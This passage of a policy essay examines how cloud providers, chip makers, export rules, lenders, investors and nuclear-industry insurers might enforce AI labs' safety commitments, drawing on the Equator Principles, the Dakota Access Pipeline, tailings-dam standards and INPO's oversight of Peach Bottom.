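Standard terms already include part of the last item. Microsoft promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give notice unless it thinks it must act immediately. In the Israeli case, it disabled specific subscriptions and said it would continue its work to protect Israel's cybersecurity.

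A lab could weaken even a carefully written clause by changing its framework, which it writes itself. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, and a contract that required it to follow its "current" framework would have stopped covering that promise the same day. The contract could instead refer to a fixed version, but that version would become outdated as models improved. Requiring the provider's consent to changes would give a competitor a veto over the lab's safety policy.

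The parties would also have to decide who pays for a pause. Under AWS's standard agreement, a suspended customer still owes the fees it incurs. A clause meant to support safety could instead excuse some of a lab's fixed payments while it repaired a dangerous model. Providers would presumably charge for taking on that risk, but the clause would remove one of the lab's financial reasons not to pause.

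### Who can reach the model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Labs promise to prevent such theft, but they store many of their weights on cloud companies' machines. AWS agrees to take "reasonable and appropriate" measures to help secure customers' data, and leaves customers responsible for configuring their accounts and encrypting what they store. It also promises not to access that data except as needed to run the service or obey the law. If someone at AWS breaks that promise, the lab has a legal claim, but to prevent the theft it needs technical barriers that work against AWS's own staff.

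In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned whether Anthropic had such barriers. Anthropic had adopted a security standard called ASL-3 for its most capable models. Habryka doubted that the company could meet the standard if executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could order someone to extract the models' weights from their own data centers.

Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that the weights would be safe even if a provider's senior executives approved stealing them. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a 14 May update had dealt with the concern by excluding "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard had to withstand.

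Habryka took this to mean that Anthropic counted a cloud company's employees as insiders and its executives as sophisticated insiders, so the standard did not cover theft by the executives. He called this "an extreme stretch of the word" because most readers would take an insider to be someone who works at Anthropic, but conceded that it was "not wholly inconsistent". He asked Anthropic to write an explicit exception for large compute providers, or at least to define "insider".

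Habryka also guessed that Anthropic thought a provider would almost certainly get caught. If that was its reasoning, Anthropic was probably right that the risk was small. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, and a cloud company that stole from one customer would lose customers of every kind. Habryka still thought executives could have a motive to steal the weights and could succeed. Whoever is right about the risk, Habryka was right to want a clearer policy, because readers of Anthropic's promise could not easily have known that it excluded some of the people best placed to take the weights, who also worked for Anthropic's competitors.

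### Nvidia's power before and after a sale

A cloud company can cut off a customer years into a contract, but a chip maker loses most of its control once it delivers the chip. Even the US government has been reluctant to restrict the use of chips that are already running. In guidance on chips for Chinese companies, the Commerce Department told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using installed chips "until further notice", according to Holland & Knight (2026).

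Nvidia has the most power over customers before the sale, when chips are scarce and it can decide whose order to fill first. But labs get much of their computing power through cloud companies, so Nvidia might have to withhold chips from Microsoft or Amazon, two of its biggest customers, to punish one lab. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, which further weakens any threat from Nvidia.

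Nvidia is not known to have made its chip supply depend on a lab's safety conduct, and its financial interests discourage it from doing so. Its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and its guarantee of OpenAI's financing, give it a reason to want both labs to avoid a disaster, but a long pause in training would reduce orders for its chips.

Nvidia has also opposed making chips that can be controlled remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post against "kill switches", arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The objection is reasonable, since a single flaw might let an attacker disable data centers around the world. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want chips that someone in the United States can turn off. Without remote control, Nvidia can refuse to supply a lab with more chips but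 has no practical way to stop it from using the ones it has.

The firmest conditions on Nvidia's sales come from export law. Since January 2026, the US government has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, applicants must certify, among other things, that there are enough chips for American buyers and checks on customers and remote access. The government therefore has some influence over how Nvidia allocates scarce chips, but its conditions concern American supply and national security, not whether an AI lab tests its models.

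### The rule of 19 November 2026

For years, US law left cloud companies free to decide whether to rent advanced chips to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center in another country could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if Nvidia could not legally ship them to it.

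The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. It exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

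The bureau defines "significant" by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The threshold is 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At Nvidia's published speeds, that is roughly 760 of its H100 chips. Heim and colleagues described data centers for advanced AI as holding tens of thousands of such chips, so the threshold also covers far smaller operations. The bureau adds together data centers that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them.

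The rule gives suppliers duties that their own terms of service did not. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who their customers are, including who indirectly owns them. A data center that buys chips for permitted work needs a license if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centers that were already renting chips this way before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

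That threat gives a company that expects to need Nvidia's next generation of chips a strong reason to comply, even though the government can't remotely shut off chips in a Malaysian data center. It will work less well on an operator that already has all the chips it wants or can buy smuggled ones. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

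The export rule has most of what a private safety clause would need. A numerical threshold triggers it, suppliers must collect evidence about ownership, and a government agency with no stake in the customer decides on licenses. The remedy is the least developed part. Suppliers can't quietly waive the rule for a favored customer, as AT&T waived its own rules for a spammer, without risking their own access to chips.

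But the rule regulates customers by nationality, so an American lab could abandon its safety framework and still rent as many chips as before, while a careful Chinese lab would need its supplier to get a license. A similar rule for enforcing safety commitments would have to make a lab's access to computing power depend on evidence about its models, such as the result of an outside test. Suppliers would find that evidence much harder to check than the address of a company's headquarters, and an official would have to decide which tests were good enough.

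## Bank loans with environmental and social conditions

Bank loans already contain most of what a safety clause in a lab's cloud contract would need. For more than twenty years, banks have set conditions on how borrowers build dams, power plants and pipelines. Many banks follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for limiting the harm that large projects do to people and the environment.

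### From a standard to a loan agreement

The Principles tell banks what to demand, so a clause that simply told a borrower to obey them would usually not be enough. As projectfinance.law's *Ensuring That Loan Documents Address Equator Principles and Trade Sanctions* explains, lenders have to turn them into specific duties. The Equator Principles' *Guidance for EPFIs on Incorporating Environmental and Social Considerations into Loan Documentation* (2014) offers model clauses. (An EPFI is a bank or other institution that has adopted the Principles.) For a risky project, the process goes roughly like this:

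1. The borrower assesses what harm the project could do, and an independent consultant reviews the assessment for the lenders.
2. If the project falls short of the standard, the borrower and the lenders agree on an action plan to close the gaps.
3. The borrower promises, in covenants, to follow the plan, report on its progress and let the lenders inspect the site and the accounts.
4. The lenders pay out the loan in stages. Before each payment, the borrower shows that it has done what the plan required by that date.
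5. The consultant visits during construction and operation, and reports to the lenders.
6. A borrower that breaches a covenant gets an agreed period to correct the breach.
7. If it fails to do so, the lenders can declare a default. They can then cancel the unpaid part of the loan, demand the rest back at once and seize the property that secures it.

A bank can send someone to see whether a borrower built a promised water treatment plant, so it gets evidence that a cloud company usually lacks. But the bank also decides whether a breach is serious enough to act on, and it is not independent, because by then it has its own money in the project.

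### A breach halfway through

Suppose a bank agrees to lend $1 billion for a dam. The action plan requires the borrower to rehouse 300 families before it receives the second half of the loan, and a total of 400 before it floods the valley. After the bank has paid out $500 million, its consultant reports that the borrower has rehoused only 100.

The bank withholds the next payment and gives the borrower 90 days to catch up. The borrower has a strong incentive to do so, because it still has to pay its builders and the interest on what it has already borrowed. If the 90 days pass and most of the families are still waiting, the bank can declare a default or grant a waiver, agreeing not to use its remedies for this breach.

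A half-built dam produces no electricity, so the bank might be able to sell it for only $200 million. If the bank grants a waiver and pays out the rest, the dam will probably open and repay the whole loan. Assume there is a 10% chance that the project fails anyway, and that the bank would then recover $400 million. Ignoring interest, the choice looks like this:

| Bank's choice | Total lent | Loss if the project fails | Chance of failure | Expected loss |
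|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $500 million | $300 million | Certain | $300 million |
| Waiver | $1 billion | $600 million | 10% | $60 million |

The bank does better with a waiver unless the chance of failure is above 50%. The families affect this calculation only to the extent that their protests might delay the dam or embarrass the bank.

A waiver can still help if the bank attaches conditions, such as a new deadline that the borrower must meet to receive the next payment. But the bank's power shrinks with each payment it makes, and once it has paid out everything, its main threat is to declare a default, which would hurt the bank too. A backer that funded an AI lab in stages would have the same problem. It could most easily insist on a safety audit before it paid, and afterwards it would be reluctant to ruin a company that held its money.

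Banks may also be lenient because they expect to be repaid whatever happens. Jang (2025), in *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency*, found that senior lenders, who are first in line for repayment, did not tighten their monitoring of most companies approaching bankruptcy. Banks were more likely to relax their monitoring when collateral fully covered the debt. Jang studied loan monitoring in general, but a well-secured bank has even less financial reason to enforce a promise that mainly protects other people.

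### What the Equator Principles require

Banks created the Equator Principles in 2003 and based them on the standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies. They adopted the fourth and current version in November 2019 (Barrett, Davies and Green, *Equator Principles Association Adopts Equator Principles 4*, 2019).

The Equator Principles (2020) cover projects costing at least $10 million that are funded through project finance, in which lenders rely on a single project's income for repayment. They also cover some corporate loans of at least $50 million. Banks sort projects into three categories by the harm they could do. Category A projects could do serious harm that is varied, irreversible or unprecedented, category B projects limited and mostly reversible harm, and category C projects little or none. The requirements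 for an assessment, an action plan and monitoring are strictest for category A.

The standard a project must meet also depends on its country. In most developing countries, it must meet the IFC's standards. In "designated countries" such as the United States, where the banks consider laws and institutions strong, it must mainly comply with national law.

A bank that adopts the Principles promises not to finance projects that fail to meet them, but the text says it creates no rights or liability. People harmed by a project therefore cannot sue a bank for ignoring the Principles. The office that runs the Principles has the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*. It does not verify how banks apply the rules, according to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. The borrower's covenants are legally binding, but only the lenders can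 enforce them.

The Equator Principles (2026) added guidance on data centers in June 2026, so banks may increasingly apply these conditions to the buildings where labs train their models. The conditions cover a data center's effects on its neighbors and the environment, but not what a lab does with the computers inside.

### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries oil about 1,170 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It crosses under the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's reservation, and the tribe feared that a leak would contaminate its main source of water. Thousands of people protested near the crossing in 2016 and 2017.

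Seventeen banks, led by Citibank, lent the project $2.5 billion. The Dutch bank ING (2017) said that before it agreed to lend, the US government had issued all the necessary permits, an independent legal review had found the project lawful, and an outside contractor had approved it. The French bank Société Générale said it supported only projects that complied with the Equator Principles. But the government did not grant the final easement, the right to cross federal land at the river, until February 2017, after the banks had committed to lend.

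The critics mainly complained that the banks had checked too little. Fredericks, Meaney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Social Cost and Material Loss* that the review met only the legal minimum and was too narrow to show how the pipeline would affect the tribe. They work for First Peoples Worldwide, which promotes Indigenous peoples' interests among investors, but their account includes facts that the banks could have discovered. The tribe had told the pipeline company about its concerns in September 2014. The Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency responsible for the crossing, had rejected a route north of the city of Bismarck partly because it threatened the city's water supply, and then approved a route that ran under the tribe's water supply.

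The lenders later hired the law firm Foley Hoag to examine the problem. *Good Practice for Managing the Social Impacts of Oil Pipelines*, a public summary of the firm's confidential report, found that US law was less strict than international standards in two important ways. The law gave less guidance on what proper consultation with a tribe involves, and it almost never required a tribe's consent for a project outside the tribe's recognized land. The IFC's standards call for consent in more situations, including some projects on land that a tribe traditionally used. Because the United States was a designated country, the banks could follow the Principles without applying that stricter rule.

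This also left the banks with little power once the protests began. If the company had obeyed US law, it had probably not breached its covenants. Société Générale's *The Dakota Access Pipeline project in the USA* (2017) said that the bank's contract legally prevented it from withdrawing. The banks could ask the company to behave differently, and ING says it did so repeatedly, but the company did not have to agree.

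Three banks sold their shares of the loan in the spring of 2017. ING announced on 21 March that it had sold its $120 million share, with the tribe's support. DNB of Norway followed within days and called the consultation with the tribe inadequate, Fortune (2017) reported. In April BNP Paribas (2017) said it had sold another $120 million. The sales took no money away from the pipeline, because they only changed which lender the company had to repay. ING also kept some of the risk that the company would default. It conceded that it had never been able to halt the project, and that lenders had even less influence after construction resumed.

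Shareholders had no more success. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had no vote in the partnership that led the project, so it pressed the banks whose shares it owned. CalPERS said its efforts did not affect the route.

The Dakota Access pipeline has operated continuously since mid-2017 (Dura, 2026, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit to Shut Down Dakota Access*). In 2020 a federal judge ordered a more rigorous environmental review of the crossing, and in May 2026 the Army Corps approved it again. The tribe filed a new lawsuit in October. Approvals granted in 2026 nearly doubled the amount of oil the pipeline may carry (Mindock, 2026, *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota*).

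The conflict may still have cost the pipeline's lead owner a lot. Its share price fell by almost 20% between August 2016 and September 2018, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose by nearly 35%. Fredericks and colleagues accept that the protests were not the only cause. Even so, a bank that had examined the tribe's objections more closely might have seen both financial and moral risks.

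The fourth version of the Principles partly closed the gap. In designated countries, banks must now consider whether to use IFC standards as guidance. If a project anywhere would seriously affect Indigenous peoples' land or heritage, an independent consultant must compare the consultation with them to the IFC's standard. Under this rule, the banks would probably have heard about the tribe's objections before lending. They could still have made the loan, because when a community's consent is unclear, the bank decides whether that is a "justified deviation" from the standard.

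### The departures of 2024

In March 2024 JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo disappeared from the Principles' list of signatories. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) of Reuters reported that Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the organization behind them, while JPMorgan said it had enough expertise of its own. Republican politicians had suggested that membership in such groups might break antitrust law. This pressure probably contributed to the banks' departure, although none of the four gave it as a reason.

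All four banks said the Principles would continue to inform their lending. Leaving did not cancel the covenants in loans they had already made, since those are separate contracts. But each bank can now set its own conditions for new loans, and Wells Fargo said it would consider the Principles "where we deem appropriate". Anthropic's directors had similar freedom when they dropped the company's promise to pause, since an institution that adopts a voluntary standard can later abandon it.

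Ten signatories voluntarily left the Equator Principles in 2024, twice as many as the year before, according to Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*. Membership fell from 138 to 126 by June 2026, according to *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) by BankTrack, which campaigns against harmful lending. Sweden's export credit agency joined in September, which would make 127 if no one has left since. The principles covered 25% more completed transactions in 2024 than in 2023, according to Equator Principles (2025).

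### Liability for polluted land

Banks also have their own reason to worry about pollution. Under the US Superfund law of 1980, the government can make the owner or operator of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, even if someone else caused the contamination. The law exempts a lender that holds a site only as security for a loan and takes no part in managing it.

In 1990 a federal appeals court narrowed that exemption in *United States v. Fleet Factors*. It said that a lender could be liable if it was involved deeply enough in a borrower's finances that it could influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste. The ruling gave banks a strong reason to inspect land before lending against it, but also a reason to avoid strict covenants, because a court might treat the power to enforce them as influence.

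In 1996, Congress changed the law so that a lender is no longer liable just because it could influence a borrower, provided it does not use that influence to run the site. A lender may monitor the borrower and enforce environmental covenants without becoming liable. It may also take over the property if it then tries to sell it reasonably quickly. The change made monitoring borrowers less risky for banks, but it also reduced what banks could lose by not monitoring them.

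Banks can still lose money indirectly. If a borrower's land is worth $10 million and would cost $12 million to clean up, the land is worthless as collateral. A large cleanup bill or fine can also leave a borrower unable to repay.

Events after 1990 suggest that if a law made cloud companies liable for any AI lab whose safety practices they could influence, some might give up their access to the lab's plans and test results to avoid that liability.

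### Whether the conditions change conduct

If banks monitor borrowers because pollution is expensive, they should monitor more when the government punishes it more severely. *Public environmental enforcement and private lender monitoring* (Choy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used environmental covenants in loan agreements to measure monitoring, and found that stricter public enforcement made lenders monitor more. Under some measures of enforcement, there is also some evidence that lenders use covenants to make up for weak regulation.

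US loan agreements routinely require the borrower to obey environmental law, which already applies to it. Some also require the borrower to disclose information about pollution or to clean it up. Even if borrowers with these stronger covenants pollute less, the covenants may not be the reason, because a company that already pollutes little can accept strict conditions at little cost, and a cautious bank may turn away heavy polluters.

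Researchers can reduce this problem by studying cases where a bank's concerns change for reasons unrelated to the borrower. When the US Environmental Protection Agency acts against one company, other companies that share its lender reduce their toxic emissions in the following years. The effect is stronger where the lender has more reason and more ability to monitor its borrowers, which suggests that banks help cause it. But it is also stronger among companies that resemble the one the agency targeted, and those companies might have cut emissions only because they expected the agency to target them next.

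The effect of Equator membership is harder to isolate. Banks that have joined tend to use more environmental covenants. Four of the largest US banks joined at different times between 2003 and 2006, so researchers can compare borrowers whose bank had already joined with borrowers whose bank had not. The departures of 2024 allow a similar comparison in reverse. Neither comparison would establish the effect of membership if banks dropped their most polluting clients when they joined, because those clients could keep polluting with another bank's money, much as the pipeline kept its loan after ING sold its share.

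Direct checks of Equator projects are discouraging. In 2020 BankTrack looked for evidence that 37 projects in high-risk industries each had a process for consulting local people and a way for them to complain. In 24 projects it found no evidence of at least one of these, including 16 where it found no evidence of either. BankTrack is a critic of the Principles, and some processes may have existed without public evidence. It also didn't compare these projects with similar ones outside the Principles, which may have been worse. But both processes are basic requirements for most projects of this kind, so the banks should have been able to show evidence of them.

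Private monitoring may also depend on public enforcement. Van Tassel's *Debt structure and environmental compliance* finds, in a theoretical model, that loan contracts add useful oversight only once public enforcement reaches a certain level, which rises with the amount of pollution. Enforcement against AI labs is probably still below that level. California's fines for ignoring a safety framework are too small to affect whether a company with billions of dollars in revenue could repay a loan, so a bank would have little financial reason to check whether such a lab had run its safety tests, unless it thought that skipping them could cause an accident large enough to bankrupt the lab.

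## Investors and insurers in mining and nuclear power

The banks that financed the Dakota Access Pipeline had loan covenants but could do little with them. Mining shareholders had no such contract, but after a disaster they persuaded companies worth about half of the industry to accept a safety standard. Also after a disaster, the owners of American nuclear plants began inspecting one another and sharing an insurer that charges badly run plants more.

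### A letter to 683 mining companies

Mining companies often use dams to store tailings, the wet, finely ground rock left after they extract the metal. On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 272 people, according to the Church of England.

Two investors, the Church of England Pensions Board and the Council on Ethics of the Swedish public pension funds, organized a response. They met engineers, regulators, mining companies and people from Brumadinho. They learned that nobody knew how many tailings dams existed or where they all were, that there was no global safety standard, and that companies had often chosen the cheapest way to store waste.

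On 5 April 2019, with the support of 96 investors, the organizers wrote to 683 listed companies, asking each to publish details of every tailings dam within 45 days, including answers to 20 questions about its engineering and management. Resources Review reports that the chief executive or board chair had to sign the answers. This gave a senior person a reason to check them. The organizers later extended the request to 726 companies.

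By June, 100 investors with $12.5 trillion in assets supported the request. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the investors might review their stakes in companies that did not release the information. More than 200 companies had released data by then. Eventually, 45 of the 50 largest mining companies responded, and the companies that responded made up 87% of the industry by market value. Only 114 companies, about 16% of those asked, gave details of their dams, but some of the others had no tailings dams. The earlier count of 200 probably includes companies that reported having none.

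In January 2020 the funds helped launch a free public database of more than 1,800 tailings dams. A later registry, which also uses governments' records, listed more than 14,000 by January 2024, and its compilers expected tens of thousands more. The investors had therefore learned about only a small share of the world's tailings dams, though these included many owned by the largest companies.

The Pensions Board managed only about £3 billion, so it could not have achieved this alone. Its coalition eventually included investors who together managed $25 trillion. That figure overstates their power over mining, because it covers everything they managed, while the 244 listed mining companies that the Pensions Board tracked were together worth about $1.8 trillion. But a large mining company could not easily replace so many shareholders with others who did not care about its dams.

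### Who adopted the standard

The two funds then helped to create the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, representing the Principles for Responsible Investment, a United Nations-backed investor network. They worked with the UN Environment Programme and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents large mining companies. The partners published the standard in August 2020. It has 77 auditable requirements under 15 principles, according to Mining Indaba's *Safer, smarter, stronger* (2025).

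Companies classify each dam by how much harm its collapse would do, regardless of how likely it is to collapse. ICMM's members promised that their dams in the two highest classes, "extreme" and "very high", would meet the standard by August 2023, and the rest by August 2025.

Most mining companies do not belong to ICMM. In December 2020 the investors asked more than 300 companies to adopt the standard and say when they would do it. They published the answers, and some investors used them to decide how to vote at annual meetings. The Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* announced that the Pensions Board would vote against the chairs of companies that had not adopted the standard. At that point 183 companies had not confirmed that they would adopt it.

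The Church of England's *Over half the mining sector by market capitalisation now committed* (2024) gives the position five years after the collapse:

| Company's position in January 2024 | Companies | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| ICMM member, committed to the standard | 24 | 38% |
| Not an ICMM member, but committed | 53 | 14% |
| Considering the standard, using a similar Canadian one, or about to reply | 41 | 13% |
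| No formal response, or using some other standard | 126 | 35% |

The investors' influence is clearest among the 53 committed companies outside ICMM, because the Pensions Board led the effort to persuade them. ICMM's members might have adopted some standard after Brumadinho anyway, since any of them could have lost its permission to mine after another collapse. The investors probably made the standard broader and more public than the industry would have made it alone.

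The threat to vote against chairs was weaker at companies with a controlling owner. The Saudi Arabian Mining Company, one of the 183, belongs mostly to the Saudi state, so outside shareholders cannot remove its chair.

### Missed deadlines and missing audits

ICMM's members missed both deadlines. Sustainable Investor's *Mining on Journey to “Holistic” Approach to Tailings Management* reports that major companies fell short in 2023. In November 2025 ICMM announced that 67% of its members' 836 tailings facilities fully met the standard, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*. The share was more than 80% in the two most dangerous classes of facility and between 53% and 65% in the others. Companies had therefore worked hardest where a collapse would do the most harm, but up to a fifth of the most dangerous dams still fell short two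 years after their deadline.

Emma Gagen, ICMM's director of data and research, said that the standard "sets a very high bar" and that companies could not work on every requirement at once. That is a fair defense when a requirement involves rebuilding part of a dam, but a weaker one when it mainly involves publishing information or writing an emergency plan.

The figures come from the companies' own disclosures, because independent auditing has not begun. The Global Tailings Management Institute, an independent body, is supposed to oversee audits and certify dams. In 2020 and 2021, the investors hoped to have such an institute by the end of 2021, but its founders announced its formation in January 2023 and launched it in January 2025 (AAP, *New independent institute to drive and assess the implementation*, 2025). It started developing the audit rules in April 2026.

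In November 2026 the institute canceled a public workshop on its progress six days beforehand, without giving a reason. Fourteen Indigenous, human rights and environmental groups protested in an open letter, published in Earthworks' *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence in the Global Tailings Management* (2026). They asked the institute to explain the cancellation, publish a timetable and write its independence from mining companies into its rules. They had reason to worry, since ICMM is one of the institute's three founders. For now, communities below a dam must rely on its owner's statements about whether it is safe.

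The standard also gives engineers and auditors very detailed guidance on what a company must disclose, but little on the manuals that staff use to operate and monitor a dam. Two auditors could therefore agree that a company had published the right information but disagree about whether its manual was good enough.

### Whether the dams are safer

ICMM says the standard has greatly improved engineering and made senior executives responsible for dams. This is plausible, but the share of dams that meet a standard does not show how many collapses the standard has prevented. Modern Mining (2026) argues that tailings failures in 2025 showed companies were not changing fast enough to keep up with the risks. The article relies on the head of a company that sells monitoring equipment, who has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

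Investors also have no influence over some dangerous dams. In 2022 a tailings dam at Jagersfontein, an old South African mine, collapsed and killed two people. The Pensions Board described it as a "legacy" site and called on governments to deal with such dams, since shareholders cannot pressure a mine that has no listed owner.

Even where dams have improved, it is hard to say how much credit the investors deserve. The Brumadinho disaster also frightened governments, insurers and mining executives, and there is no similar group of companies that the investors did not focus on to compare with. The investors can claim more credit for the 2019 disclosures, because companies published them in direct response to the investors' letter.

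The collapse gave the investors a cause that no mining company could publicly dismiss. They also asked questions whose answers outsiders could count, so they could name the companies that did not answer. But they had no inspectors, and the only penalties they could impose were voting their shares or selling them. This pressure got promises and data from most large companies but did not make them meet the deadlines.

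### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise standards. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run plant looks like and can tell when an excuse is weak.

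After an inspection, INPO's staff present their findings to the company's chief executive in person. They also rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and return sooner if the rating is poor. INPO does not publish the ratings. Secrecy may make employees more willing to admit problems, but it also prevents neighbors and investors from pressing a company to fix them.

Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. But it has the support of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the companies whose plants it insures.

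After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each reactor site so that owners could pay to clean up after an accident. According to the NRC, only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells this insurance to plant owners. An owner that lost its cover would therefore risk its own money and struggle to comply with federal rules.

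Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, gave the regulator a copy of the NEIL policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. The policy ran from April 2014 to April 2015 and gave NEIL several ways to act on poor safety:

- If INPO put the plant in category 5, the owner had seven days to tell NEIL and would have to pay an extra premium.
- If the plant broke NEIL's own minimum engineering standards, NEIL could raise the premium, make the owner bear more of any loss, or suspend some of the cover.
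- If NEIL found a dangerous condition and the owner did not fix it on request, NEIL could immediately stop covering the damage it might cause.
- If the regulator ordered a shutdown, NEIL could suspend the whole policy.
- If INPO suspended or canceled the operator's membership and the owner failed to report this within five business days, the policy would end automatically, unless NEIL heard of it from someone else in that time.

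NEIL's threats to use these powers are easier to believe than a bank's threat to enforce a loan covenant. Suspending cover reduces what NEIL might have to pay, whereas declaring a default may cause the loss the bank fears.

### Paying for another company's accident

The owners also share large losses. The South Texas Project paid a premium of $4.785 million for the year. If accidents at any of the plants in the pool cost more than NEIL could pay, NEIL could demand up to another $47.85 million from the project, ten times the premium, even if the project had run its own reactors perfectly.

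Suppose 20 plants each pay a premium of $5 million, and an accident at one of them leaves NEIL $600 million short. NEIL divides the shortfall in proportion to the premiums, so each plant owes $30 million. A plant already paying an extra premium because of poor safety would owe a larger share. The other 19 owners would have been better off making the careless one improve before the accident.

This arrangement covers damage to the plant and the cost of making it safe. Under a separate federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also share the cost of compensating the public after a very large accident.

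The owners may police one another mainly because the regulator might restrict every reactor in the country after another meltdown, rather than because they share insurance losses. A long shutdown can cost an owner more than the largest payment NEIL can demand. Nuclear companies in the 1980s could also help each other without losing much business, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories. AI labs that insured one another would have a similar reason to want each other's models tested, but they compete for the same customers and would be much more reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their work.

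### How Peach Bottom changed its managers

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could do and where it needed the regulator. The president of Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant's two reactors, sent the regulator a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed years of warnings (Austin, 1988). The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes what the regulator did.

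| Period | What INPO did | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 to June 1985 | Found declining performance and told the company's two top executives | Saw a reactor operator apparently asleep on duty and called the company to a meeting |
| December 1985 to June 1986 | Rated the plant 5; Pate wrote to the chief executive and met both executives privately | Proposed a fine for operators' errors and wrote to the chief executive |
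| October and November 1986 | Raised the rating to 4 | Sent its chairman to meet the chief executive |
| March 1987 | Took no known part in the shutdown | Ordered the company to shut down the plant |
| August to October 1987 | Told a committee of directors that the recovery plan would not last; rated the plant 5 again | Stopped reviewing the plan until the company revised it |
| January to April 1988 | Pate wrote to the board, blaming senior management | Asked to see what the company told INPO, and received a revised plan |
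| August 1988 to April 1989 | Reported continuing weaknesses in training and supervision | Proposed a $1.25 million fine, accepted the plan and allowed a restart |

INPO knew the plant was badly run but not how badly. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw in the control room. When nothing changed, they told the regulator, which ordered the shutdown a week later, on 31 March 1987.

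Witnesses interviewed in the company's own investigation described behavior that INPO's inspectors had missed, including video games, rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. People behave differently when inspectors visit, so periodic inspections are better at finding poor equipment and training than at showing how staff normally behave.

At first the company mainly blamed the operators. In September 1987 its executives told the regulator that the problems were mostly confined to the plant, although INPO and an outside consultant had told them the causes lay at headquarters. In October the chief executive, James Everett, asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

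Pate then wrote to the directors on 11 January 1988, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers but had apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owning utilities, and the regulator.

John Austin, the president, forwarded the letter to the regulator on 29 January, noting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local group critical of the industry. Everett had left by mid-April. Under a new chief executive, the company submitted a revised plan that assigned a senior executive solely to nuclear power.

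### The regulator's part and INPO's part

The timing suggests that Pate's letter helped end both executives' careers at the company. But INPO had been warning the same two men for three years, and they had kept their jobs. The shutdown made it much more expensive for the directors to ignore INPO. It cost the company $58 million in 1987, and in early 1988 the state's utility commission ordered the company to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant could restart.

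The regulator therefore gave the directors a financial reason to act, and INPO told them whom to hold responsible. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) attributes the company's improved response to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". INPO's record before 1987 gives little reason to think it would eventually have persuaded the board without a shutdown.

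NEIL's role is less clear. Philadelphia Electric had agreed in November 1984 to let INPO send NEIL every evaluation of its reactors, so NEIL would have known about the category 5 rating long before the shutdown. None of these accounts describes NEIL raising the company's premium or threatening its cover. The terms in the South Texas policy may also have been stricter than those in force in the 1980s. Other financial pressure came after the executives had left, when the utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom sued Philadelphia Electric for their losses in July 1988.

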